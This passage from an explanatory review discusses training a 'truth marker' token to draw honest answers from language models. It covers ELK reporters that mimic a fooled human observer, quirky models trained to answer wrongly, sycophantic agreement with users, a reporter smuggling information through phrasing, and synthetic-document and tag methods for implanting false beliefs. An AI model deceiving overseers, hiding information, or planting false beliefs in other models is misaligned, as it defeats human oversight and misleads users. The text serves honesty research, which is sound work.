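More data increases the penalty for shared errors if the error rate stays the same. With 100,000 answers and 200 shared errors, the penalty is about 2,081 bits. For a single shared error among 10,000 answers, it is about 15 bits. Random typing mistakes are less harmful because experts wouldn't endorse them either, so both rules incur the same penalty. Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized AI that performs optimally in all circumstances. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that such an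 AI can learn to predict, the AI will always be the evaluation simulator.

Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about data errors, and think an error rate of one in a billion may be achievable with enough care. They suggest penalizing an answer only if people find it clearly worse than an alternative. They also suggest training an AI critic to point out how a human judgment might be wrong, so that people can leave doubtful cases unlabeled. Developers could also look for the few labels that most influence how the model answers disputed questions, then recheck or discard them.

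A developer training a truth marker could follow this advice by marking only statements that are beyond dispute. But the marked statements would then be easier, and the marker would have to generalize further to apply to statements about the nanobots.

### Labels that contradict the experts

The developer could also look for statements on which the two rules disagree. If she can learn the truth another way, each true label that experts would have rejected is evidence against the expert rule. Twenty such labels among 10,000 answers would give that rule the same 208-bit penalty.

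Mathematics is a good place to look. In 1769 Euler conjectured that it takes at least five positive fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 two mathematicians found that

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

Anyone can check the equation with a calculator, although an expert in 1965 might well have expected it to be false. Measurements can also show whether a statement is true. Friedl and colleagues mention that astronomers had calculated Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and that Johann Galle corrected this position by one degree when he saw the planet through a telescope in 1846.

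Labels like these count against the rule "what experts would guess before they looked", but they perfectly fit the rule "what experts would say after seeing the proof or the measurement", because the developer got them from proofs and measurements.

Christiano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the vault. They imagine a person who operates it, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer will sometimes be wrong. But if there are a hundred software faults that a human operator could think of exploiting, a reporter that simulates an observer who checks for all of them could get every label right and still miss an attack based on some property of transistors that no human knows about. People could use AI assistants to learn more about transistors, but Christiano and colleagues reply that training may find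 some kinds of knowledge much more efficiently than even automated science can, so the predictor could stay ahead of what people learn.

Whether a model learns "true" or "what experts would endorse" matters more in some subjects than in others. It hardly matters for mathematical statements that have proofs, because experts would endorse any such statement after seeing a correct proof, and a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. The same is largely true of chess endgames that computers have solved completely and forecasts of events we can wait for. Software is less clear because a program can pass every test and still have a fault.

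Labels from physical measurements also fit the rule "what the instrument will show". The camera in the vault is an instrument too, so this rule fails in the same way as the human simulator. Some questions can't be settled safely by measurement, such as what the nanobots would do, and others can't be settled by it at all, such as what would have happened if a government had chosen another policy. Labels from mathematics can make the "true" rule more plausible for these questions, but they can't rule out a marker that means "provable" in mathematics and "what experts think" elsewhere.

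### Penalizing the wrong rule

If the labels can't separate the rules, developers could try to penalize the human simulator for how it works inside. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties, including one on computation time. A direct translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, while a human simulator has to do a person's reasoning from scratch, so the penalty should favor honesty. It might not if the training questions are easy, since simulating a person would then take little computation. They think a clever choice of training questions might solve this problem, but they don't settle whether it would.

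Early in 2022 their organization, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for other ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals, for which it paid out $274,000. One popular idea was to reward the reporter if its answers helped another AI with some task, since true answers should be more useful than what a human would believe. But a reporter could give false answers and still pass on useful information by varying its phrasing. Another idea was to penalize answers that change abruptly when the world changes only a little. If a screen goes up in front of the camera slightly faster each time, the human simulator suddenly switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe" once the screen is too fast for the camera to catch. But it is hard to define a small change. If the predictor represents the world as a list of sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the list,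 even though the world it describes is very different.

The Alignment Research Center grouped about 90% of the submissions by the counterexamples that defeat them. It rejects a proposal if anyone can describe one conceivable case in which the proposal fails, so a truth marker could fail this test and still work on the models that developers build.

### What else the marker might come to mean

Other commenters on Nardo's post doubted that the marker would stay outside the text for long. One argued that training would place it close to other truth-related concepts, which are close to claims of truthfulness, which are close to false claims of truthfulness. If the context then suggested a story about manipulation, the marker might fit into the story as one more trick. The commenter compared the marker to a new color that flashes in a person's mind whenever they read something true. The person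 would learn a strong association but could still question it, as people question other intuitions they can't explain. The commenter still thought various special tokens were worth trying as a way to nudge a model.

A developer could respond by placing marked statements inside lies, satire and ghost stories during training, so that the model learns to rely on the marker in any context. Only experiments with tags can show whether this works. The marker's meaning also has to be somewhat close to the ordinary concept of truth, because a marker unrelated to that concept would mean only "resembles the marked examples", which doesn't help with a new question.

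Another commenter worried about false statements being marked as true by mistake. Hardly anything in ordinary text is always true, so a model should start by assigning a very low probability to the marker always indicating truth. A false statement after the marker may then lead the model to treat it as the sign of a narrator who is usually truthful but lies when it suits him.

This seems to depend on the kind of mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives a probability of 99% to a careful editor who sometimes slips and 1% to a deceiver. It then sees a marked statement with the wrong date for a minor battle. If the editor makes this sort of mistake once in 1,000 statements and the deceiver, who gains nothing from it, once in 10,000, the probability of the deceiver falls to about 0.1%. Suppose instead that the false statement is that a dangerous product is safe. If the deceiver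 says something like this once in 100 statements and the editor once in 10,000, the probability of the deceiver rises to about 50%. Developers should therefore worry most about errors that would benefit somebody.

The variant that makes a model accept any marked premise drew a different objection. A commenter pointed out that if outside-text can reset every character's values, it can install terrible values as easily as good ones. Without outside-text, a model has to follow the conventions of human storytelling, which at least lean toward happy endings. Another participant compared the marker to religious awe and social pressure, which also make people absorb beliefs. The comparison supports the objection, since those beliefs can be false and harmful.

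The objection is weaker against a marker that only elicits answers to factual questions, because such a marker doesn't set any character's goals. Developers could also have their software delete the token from users' input, but this wouldn't stop the developers, or anyone who stole the model, from marking a false premise as true.

### From easy questions to hard ones

The marker has to work on questions that are harder than any in its training. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, gave an early reason to hope that this is possible. They trained models to give wrong answers in certain contexts, then used truth probes, small classifiers that try to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. In the middle layers, probes trained on easy examples also did well on hard ones, and probes trained in contexts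 where the model answered truthfully also worked in contexts where it didn't. So the models still represented the right answer while they were writing the wrong one. A marker would have to make the model put this information into words, which a probe doesn't do.

Experiments on ordinary accuracy give mixed results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that, across ten levels of difficulty in six benchmarks, training helped less as the gap between the training and test levels grew, whether the training questions were easier or harder. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that, on problems of varying complexity, most training methods improved results on hard problems even when the training problems were all easy. Plain fine-tuning, the simplest way to train a marker, was the exception. These experiments don't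 directly measure honesty, since a model can fail a hard question because it doesn't know the answer.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested for truth more directly. They trained a probe on very easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tried it on harder tasks alongside methods that use no labels. In one task, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a math problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. In another task, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly all the methods' answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

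We would expect these failures from the argument about the two rules. A method can pick up agreement or political leaning instead of truth if the model represents either of these more prominently. However, with the larger of two Llama 3.1 models, the probe trained on number comparisons did strikingly well, ranking a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one 87% of the time. With the smaller model, the figure was 67%.

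Canavan and colleagues also mixed the math solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method should give the opinions middling scores, but every method that used no labels for the hard task was about as confident about the opinions as about the math. A marker that behaved this way would give a firm answer about the nanobots even if the model had no basis for one. The study covers prompts and probes but not fine-tuning, so we can't be sure that a marker would have the same weaknesses.

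*Spilling the Beans* (2025), which bears on the choice of labels, fine-tuned models to admit when they had just given a false answer, then tested whether this made them more honest in other situations. One training set consisted of hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training on admissions that matched the facts largely failed to improve the model's honesty elsewhere, but matching the admissions to what the model believed restored most of the improvement.

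This is a problem for a developer who wants to use surprising truths, such as the equation that refuted Euler. They help separate truth from expert opinion, but if the model doesn't believe them, it may learn that the marker means something other than "this is what I believe". The best labels are ones that the model believes but experts would have rejected, and the developer can't easily identify them. The conflict should shrink as models improve. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and well-informed AI gives honest answers exactly when it gives true ones.

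The method of Harris and colleagues is the closest thing to a trained marker in these studies. During training, they label prompts with how good the evaluator is, then ask for answers under a label for a better evaluator than any in the training data. In one experiment, they asked a 7-billion-parameter model whether a user's answers to one-digit addition problems were correct. They varied the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer and used a label in the prompt to indicate how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, they tested the model with the label set to 0% suggestibility, which was outside the training range.

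| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Individual runs varied a lot around the averages. The method worked well in six of nine runs, but in the other three the model kept agreeing with users. The model also had to extrapolate less than it might seem. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points depending on the evaluator. The less suggestible evaluators in training therefore already rewarded the right answer more, and the 0% label only extended this pattern.

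In their other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on slanted political articles, each with a label naming its slant, and then asked for articles under the new label "UNBIASED". An AI grader rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the label undid a little under half of the drop.

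A label that never occurred in training could probably work because the word "unbiased" already had a meaning for the model. A reserved token would have no such meaning. The developer would also use the same marker as in training but ask harder questions, whereas the questions in the addition experiment stayed easy enough for any evaluator to check.

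## What experiments show about training models to trust marked text

Experiments since 2023 show that ordinary training can teach a model to absorb text with one tag more readily than text with another. But models also absorb false text that has no marker, and even some that is labeled as false, so a truth marker alone would not determine what a model believes.

### Tags that began as random letters

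In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on data containing two meaningless tags, one reliable and one unreliable. They took 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Some training examples were questions about the strings, such as "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". Others were definitions, each made up of a tag of six random characters, a string and a name. The name was right in definitions with the reliable tag and wrong in those with the unreliable tag.

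In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new strings but no questions about them, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was accurate. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about the new strings, the model's answers fit the definitions more often if those definitions had the reliable tag. They call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage had changed how the model learned from later text, although nobody had designed the training to do that.

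The model predicted the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, so the tag didn't just affect memorization. To answer that xyz was a queen, the model had to combine the definition with what it had already learned about Cleopatra. The tag therefore changed the model's output and also which information it relied on in a further step of reasoning.

The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. The main model was Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters. Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. It also appeared in the larger GPT-Neo models and in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but the results for T5-3B were unclear. All of these models are small and old by 2026 standards.

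Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how reliable the tags were. When the tags were unrelated to accuracy, the model ignored them. When they were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions. A marker that is nearly always right can therefore lead a model to accept a false statement despite contrary evidence, which gives a developer another reason to worry about a few errors among her marked statements.

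One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. When asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better if the definition had carried the reliable tag rather than the unreliable one, but it did best with a third tag that first appeared in the second stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues aren't sure why. Perhaps the first stage mainly taught the model to distrust the unreliable tag. However, when they trained the model on all the examples in a single stage, it absorbed definitions with the reliable tag more than those with the new one.

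*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar experiment with named sources. Two outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described the same fictional chatbots differently. Other descriptions, given without a source, agreed with TechNews 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the time, and with BusinessNews otherwise. The models learned to give the more reliable source's answer. As with the random tags, "reliable" meant only that a source agreed with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could learn to trust conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings in the same way, if enough of its training text seems to support them.

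### Why ordinary training might have this effect

One explanation concerns gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change its penalty on an example. Write $g_D$ for the gradient on a definition and $g_Q$ for the gradient on a question about the same string. In the simplest form of training, a small step of size $\eta$ on the definition changes the penalty on the question by about

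$$\Delta L_Q \approx -\eta\,(g_D \cdot g_Q)$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product $g_D \cdot g_Q$ is large and positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If the gradients are at right angles, the model can memorize the definition without getting better at answering the question.

In the first stage, such alignment helps the model when a definition is accurate and hurts it when a definition is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore suggest that the model ends up with better-aligned gradients for the reliable tag. They measured the alignment for new definitions before the model had trained on them, and it was indeed higher with the reliable tag. (The squared distance between gradients didn't show this, probably because the gradients for the reliable tag were also longer.)

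Training on small batches of examples is known to favor parameters at which different examples have similar gradients. In line with this, the effect weakened as the batches grew and effectively disappeared when each batch contained almost the whole dataset. With batches that large, though, the model did worse on all the questions, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't conclude that batch size was responsible.

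Another explanation is that the model stores definitions with the two tags in slightly different places and learns to use only the definitions in one of them. If the model looked up the tag when answering, we might expect a simple classifier to find the tag in its activations at that point. The classifier couldn't do this when the definitions had their usual word order, so the model probably wasn't looking up the tag. It may still have learned to use definitions from one place without representing which tag they had.

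Krasheninnikov and colleagues find it useful to describe the tags as having come to mean "this is true" and "this is false", but they don't count this as an explanation, because it wouldn't have allowed anyone to predict the result. They also tried the ordinary words "is" and "isn't" in place of the tags. Models absorbed the "is" statements better than the "isn't" statements when the test asked for a name. There was no clear difference when the test asked for a fact such as the person's country, which required more reasoning.

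### False facts in ordinary documents

A developer who trains a truth marker also has to consider what a model learns from text without one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on documents that took a false claim for granted, such as that professionals bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

The method is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model first writes several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, including its causes and consequences. It then proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, and writes and revises them. Slocum and colleagues usually generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to predict the text. The model usually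 began to treat the fact as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

When all 40,000 documents were paraphrases of the same description, the model repeated the fact when asked directly just as often as it did with more varied documents. But it was much less likely to use the fact when reasoning about something else.

Slocum and colleagues tested for this sort of use in three ways. They gave the model tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They asked about consequences, such as safety rules in bakery kitchens. They also asked for rough estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Across 24 false facts, the fine-tuned models usually answered in line with the false claim, as did models given only a persuasive system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation).

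Fine-tuning on the documents changed what the models relied on as well as what they said. When Slocum and colleagues challenged the false fact, the fine-tuned models usually defended it, while models with only the system prompt often gave it up. The researchers told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find mistakes in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Longer reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3-32B, which is designed to reason before it answers, changed sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

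The most implausible facts were exceptions. One model learned the false law that gravity follows an inverse cube and used it to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticize a text that stated this law, it could identify the law as false. Such a model doesn't rely on either the false law or the true one in every context, so it is hard to say which it believes.

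### What truth probes found

Slocum and colleagues also trained a standard truth probe on the models' internal activations for 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to statements about the implanted facts. The probe usually classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most egregious falsehoods. However, a persuasive system prompt produced the same result, although models given only the prompt often abandoned the falsehood when challenged. A "true" reading from such a probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

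In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to detect implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they hadn't trained the model on. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

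This probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five dated shortly before. Any probe of this kind can detect a false law of gravity but can fail to distinguish a false claim about recent news from ordinary knowledge, because such a claim contradicts little that the model knows.

The trace needn't mean that the model disbelieves the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that such a probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have been detecting an unusual style.

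### How much the source matters

In these experiments, the models absorbed claims from text that merely read like documents about the world. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the documents' apparent authority was responsible by rewriting them with real, well-known people and institutions, with believable invented ones, and with none. This made no difference to how strongly the models believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the belief on some tests, but this also made the documents more generic.

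*Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) reports that style did matter for earlier models. Researchers presented false information as Twitter posts, blogs, news reports and research papers, and the models gave wrong answers more often when the style was more credible. The two results don't directly conflict, because a tweet differs from a research paper in much more than the names it mentions.

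The earlier study shows why answers alone are a poor test of belief. Alpaca, one of the first chatbots built on Meta's LLaMA models, answered 81.1% of the questions correctly without the false texts. Full fine-tuning on 1,846 false texts lowered this to 67.5%, while putting only 80 such texts in its prompt lowered it to 39.4%. By this measure, the prompt was more effective than training, but in the later experiments it was the beliefs from a prompt that collapsed under questioning.

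If models already treat ordinary documents as evidence about the world, a marker that means "true" adds less than we might expect. It would have to make the model trust marked text more than plausible unmarked articles, which would still affect the model's beliefs.

### Documents labeled false

Slocum and colleagues tried the reverse of a truth marker. At the top of every synthetic document, they put a notice that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. In another version, a longer preamble listed which claims were false. Both warnings weakened belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. A notice that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan" was no more effective. When asked directly, the models easily recognized that documents with these warnings were untrustworthy. They either didn't use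 this ability during training or learned the false claims in spite of it.

So the label changed neither the models' answers about plausible facts nor what they relied on. This may be partly because the model still has to predict "450°F" in a passage about baking, regardless of the notice. It can reduce its penalty on these documents by learning either that cakes bake at 450°F in documents with the notice or that they bake at 450°F everywhere. Training doesn't reward it for limiting the fact to documents with the notice.

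Slocum and colleagues' standard method has the same kind of leak. Every synthetic document began with a fixed, meaningless prefix that the web pages lacked, and the model wasn't trained to predict the prefix. The model still believed the false fact in conversations without the prefix, although it could have learned to use the fact only after the prefix. The prefix's main effect was that the model brought up the fact less often when it was irrelevant. Without such precautions, a model with a false belief about a drug for ALS, a nerve disease, mentioned the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy.

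Telling a model to pretend had a much larger effect. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt said that a set of facts was false but told the model to act as if they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer showed the false belief. They speculate that training changed the part of the model used for role-play but not the part used for telling the truth. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document, where it lowered belief on some tests but didn't prevent it altogether.

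In a short post on the forum LessWrong, the user gabeorosan reports informal fine-tuning experiments with other labels. Saying outright that a document was false had little effect. Attributing it to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's statement that it was false, significantly lowered the model's belief. The user argues that a model can make better use of a frame that resembles its earlier training text, where novels and expert rebuttals are common and articles that begin by denying everything that follows are rare.

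If that is right, a truth marker that resembles something familiar, such as the heading of a reference book, might work better. But novelists can imitate familiar headings, and a reserved token was supposed to avoid this problem.

### Source labels in pre-training

Developers could also add labels from the start of pre-training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses documents without labels, because models trained only with labels did worse when the labels were missing.

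In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score on nine tasks that an ordinary model reached after 100 billion. Labels for quality, topic or format made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained quality scores can help as much as addresses, but coarse labels don't help. Using addresses and fine-grained scores together gave no further benefit.

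A web address helps a model predict text because it narrows down who the author might be. In Nardo's formula, it shifts weight toward the processes that write for that website. A marker that is either present or absent is about as coarse as a label can be, so these results give little reason to expect it to speed up learning. More importantly, we can't tell from a higher benchmark score whether the model treats Wikipedia's statements as true or just predicts its text better.

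Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, using artificial languages generated by formal grammars, that training with labels made models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short passage. When a label gives the source, a model has less need to infer it from the words. A truth marker might likewise make a model worse at judging unmarked text, which is most of what it reads.

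### One tag for any fact

Developers using synthetic documents normally have to fine-tune a model again for each set of false facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever someone writes in a "facts" tag. This is close to the version of outside-text in which a model accepts any premise a developer marks.

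They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subjects, and hundreds of documents for most of them. Each training example put a fact in the tag and followed it with a document that assumed the fact was true. They also included some true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary conversations in which the tag was absent, empty or irrelevant. They then put a new fact in the tag and talked to the model as usual. If the tag said that New York City was the capital of Canada and lay in the Himalayas, they might ask for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital, or for its elevation.

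Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B showed similar trends. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and belief was lower for false facts from two public datasets.

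The belief rate combines acting on a fact with not mentioning where it came from. A smaller experiment with 40 training facts reports the two separately:

| Documents per training fact | Answers that act on the new fact | Answers that act on it without citing the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30% | 8% |
| 1 | 44% | 21% |
| 100 | 56% | 28% |
| 500 | 57% | 32% |

Training nearly doubled the share of answers that acted on the tagged fact. Among those answers, the share that cited the prompt fell from about 73% to 44%.

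The model with the tag did almost as well on questions about consequences and on rough estimates as models fine-tuned on each fact separately, except for events after its training data ended. It had no earlier information about those events, so it tended to attribute the facts to the prompt. Its beliefs were also weaker when a user pushed back twice and claimed that authoritative sources disagreed.

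Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without citing the tag. This raised the belief rate, but they point out that it may only have taught the model not to mention the tag, without changing what it believes.

The researchers also examined the model's internal state with a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words that state is leading toward. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the tag contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In the trained model, they appeared about as strongly for a false fact in the tag as for a true one. This suggests the trained model wasn't going along with the false fact while internally rejecting it. However, the trained models also showed fewer of these words for false statements in the system prompt outside the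 tag, so training may have made them somewhat less skeptical in general.

At the learning rate Sutradhar and Roger chose, training didn't increase the model's belief in false facts when the tag was absent, but it did at higher learning rates. In their first attempts to use the tag in safety tests, the tag didn't clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt. They don't claim that the model believes tagged facts about its own situation, because the model might just be going along with them.

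### Accepting a statement and answering a question

These experiments show that training can lead a model to absorb marked statements, but not that marked questions draw out knowledge that people lack. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and tested whether the model used them. In a direct query, the model has to supply the statement, and people may be unable to check it.

The "facts" tag would be a particularly poor tool for direct queries. Sutradhar and Roger did not train the model to predict the words inside the tag, and most of the statements it saw there were false. The model learned to accept what other people put in the tag, so if we asked it to fill in the tag itself, we would have no reason to expect the answer to reflect its own view of the world. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' reliable tag is closer to a truth marker, but it also fits more than one rule, including "agrees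 with the answers in the training data".

Synthetic documents could still help to test a truth marker, because they can supply statements that a model believes but experts would reject, which are otherwise hard to find. A researcher could train a model on documents in which an invented fact is true but every expert denies it. She would need to check that the model had absorbed both the fact and the experts' denial, train the marker on other facts, and then ask a marked question about the invented one. An answer that affirmed the invented fact would suggest that the marker draws on what the model believes, while a denial would suggest that it draws on what experts endorse. Even a clear result would cover only facts that a person can write documents about.

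## Separating claims from facts throughout the training data

A developer who adds a truth marker to a finished language model has to work against everything the model learned from unmarked text. She could instead label all the text before training. The sentence "Breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck" would then enter the training data only as a record that a certain author wrote it on a certain date. The model would have to estimate separately whether the sentence is true, and anyone could ask it for this estimate.

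The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio plans to separate claims from facts throughout the training data of the Scientist AI, a system he is trying to build with LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They specify what each part of the system must do and argue that the result would be accurate and safe, but they report no experiments.

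### From sentences to records

The labeling step, which Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualization, turns each piece of text into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation gives a measured value, the output of a program that was run, or a proven statement. A communication act gives what a named source said or wrote, along with the venue and time. One of their examples is the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which in 2025 stated that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record that the society made this claim is true even though the claim is false. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same plan, Bengio called this step "truthification" because it turns text that may be false into statements that are all true.

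By default, text is recorded as a communication act, meaning that somebody said it, even if it comes from a scientific paper. This also covers text that claims nothing, such as "Hello!", and expressions of taste, such as "Red is the best color". "Torture is wrong" becomes a record that somebody said torture is wrong, which people can accept whether or not they think moral statements can be true. Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the system would discover moral truths, and they limit their argument to claims that are definitely true or false.

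The default also handles prefaces like the one to *Robinson Crusoe*, which would enter the data as something Defoe published and so couldn't establish anything as fact. If a web page imitated the form of a factual observation, the imitation would be recorded as part of what the page said. Authors can't write the label themselves because the people who prepare the data assign it.

Few statements would count as factual observations. Bengio said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that the easiest ones to collect are mathematical proofs that a computer has checked and, above all, the outputs of programs. Measurements need more care, because instruments are noisy and experimenters sometimes cheat. He suggested that measurements might need their own syntax, which would indicate only that somebody observed the result.

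The boundary between claims and facts is less clear than the definition suggests. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although it is a conclusion from many measurements, not a measurement or a proof. Elsewhere they say scientific theories should enter the training data as communication acts, so that the system can doubt the current consensus. Someone would have to decide which conclusions are safe enough to exempt from this rule.

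Factual observations and hypotheses both use factual syntax, a form of words reserved for statements about the world itself. For example, "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is in factual syntax even though nobody yet knows whether it is true. Unlike a truth marker, which asserts the sentence that follows it, factual syntax only makes clear that the question is whether the sentence is true. Each such sentence names a variable that equals 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The records supply the values of some variables, and the system has to infer the values of the others, which are called latent variables.

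### The Predictor and the Explainer

The main component, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns a probability, $Q(y \mid x)$. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n) = \frac{P_0(y, x, D_n)}{P_0(x, D_n)}$$

where $D_n$ stands for the $n$ records in the dataset and $P_0$ is the prior, the probabilities before the system has seen any records. The prior covers a huge range of causal models. Each of these is a program that specifies how every fact depends on other facts and on chance, and shorter programs start with more weight. Programs that predict the records well gain weight at the expense of the rest.

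Nardo's formula for language models has a similar structure, but it weights the processes that might have written the prompt. The Scientist AI instead weights explanations of how the world works, including why people say what they say, to calculate the probability that a statement is true.

No computer could calculate this posterior exactly, so the Predictor must approximate it. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when $Q$ equals $P_n$ on every query. They call such a Predictor honest because its answers depend on the prior, the data and the type of model, not on what would happen if somebody acted on those answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if it has a bad prior, too little data or too little computing power.

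Most records are communication acts, so a Predictor could do well by forecasting who says what, without estimating whether any of it is true. A second component, the Explainer, is meant to prevent this. It proposes a few latent statements that might help explain a given query. For the Flat Earth record, it might propose that members of the society distrust official sources. Whenever a record has the form "A said $x$", the Explainer must include "$x$ is true" among the possible causes.

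The Predictor then gives each proposed statement a probability and uses these probabilities to calculate how likely the record was. When training adjusts the Predictor to give the record a higher probability, it also adjusts the probability of "$x$ is true". The Predictor doesn't have to accept $x$, but it must assign it a probability. This trains the Predictor on factual syntax even in subjects like psychology and history, where almost all the data consists of things people said.

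The Explainer can also help the system answer questions. For example, the network's first guess about a mathematical conjecture might be poor but improve after it evaluates the steps of a proof sketch. The system can sample several sets of latent statements, estimate the answer under each, and average the results. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the two components the generator and the estimator. They argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, because it evaluates whatever the generator proposes. However, a one-sided choice of proposals could still skew the average if the system samples only a few.

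### Three websites and a headache

Suppose $x$ is the claim that a certain herb relieves headaches, and the system gives it a prior probability of 0.1. Three websites say that it does. Each would say so with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. (All these numbers are invented.) One website's statement therefore multiplies the odds of $x$ by 0.6/0.2, or 3. If the websites judged the herb independently, the odds rise from 1:9 to 27:9, and

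$$P(x) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.6^3}{0.1 \times 0.6^3 + 0.9 \times 0.2^3} = \frac{0.0216}{0.0288} = 0.75$$

If the second and third websites copied the first, their statements add no evidence about the herb. The odds rise only to 3:9, so $P(x)$ is 0.25 no matter how many more websites copy the claim.

In practice, the system would have to infer whether the websites had copied. Suppose it initially assigns copying and independence equal probability. The three websites are much more likely to agree if two of them copied (0.24) than if all three were independent (0.0288), so their agreement raises the probability of copying to 89%. The probability of $x$ is then about 30%. Dates and identical wording would provide more evidence about copying, which is one reason to keep the source and time in each record.

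We can now compare the probability that the herb works with the probability that a fourth website, which behaves like the second and third, will say that it works:

| Assumption about the second and third websites | Probability that the herb works | Probability that a fourth website says so |
|---|---|---|
| They decided independently | 75% | 50% |
| They copied the first | 25% | 100% |
| Unknown, with equal chances at first | 30% | 95% |

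A language model continuing the words "A fourth website says that the herb" should use the last column, while somebody who wants to treat a headache needs the middle one. In the bottom row, a system could be nearly certain what the next website will say and still think the herb probably doesn't work.

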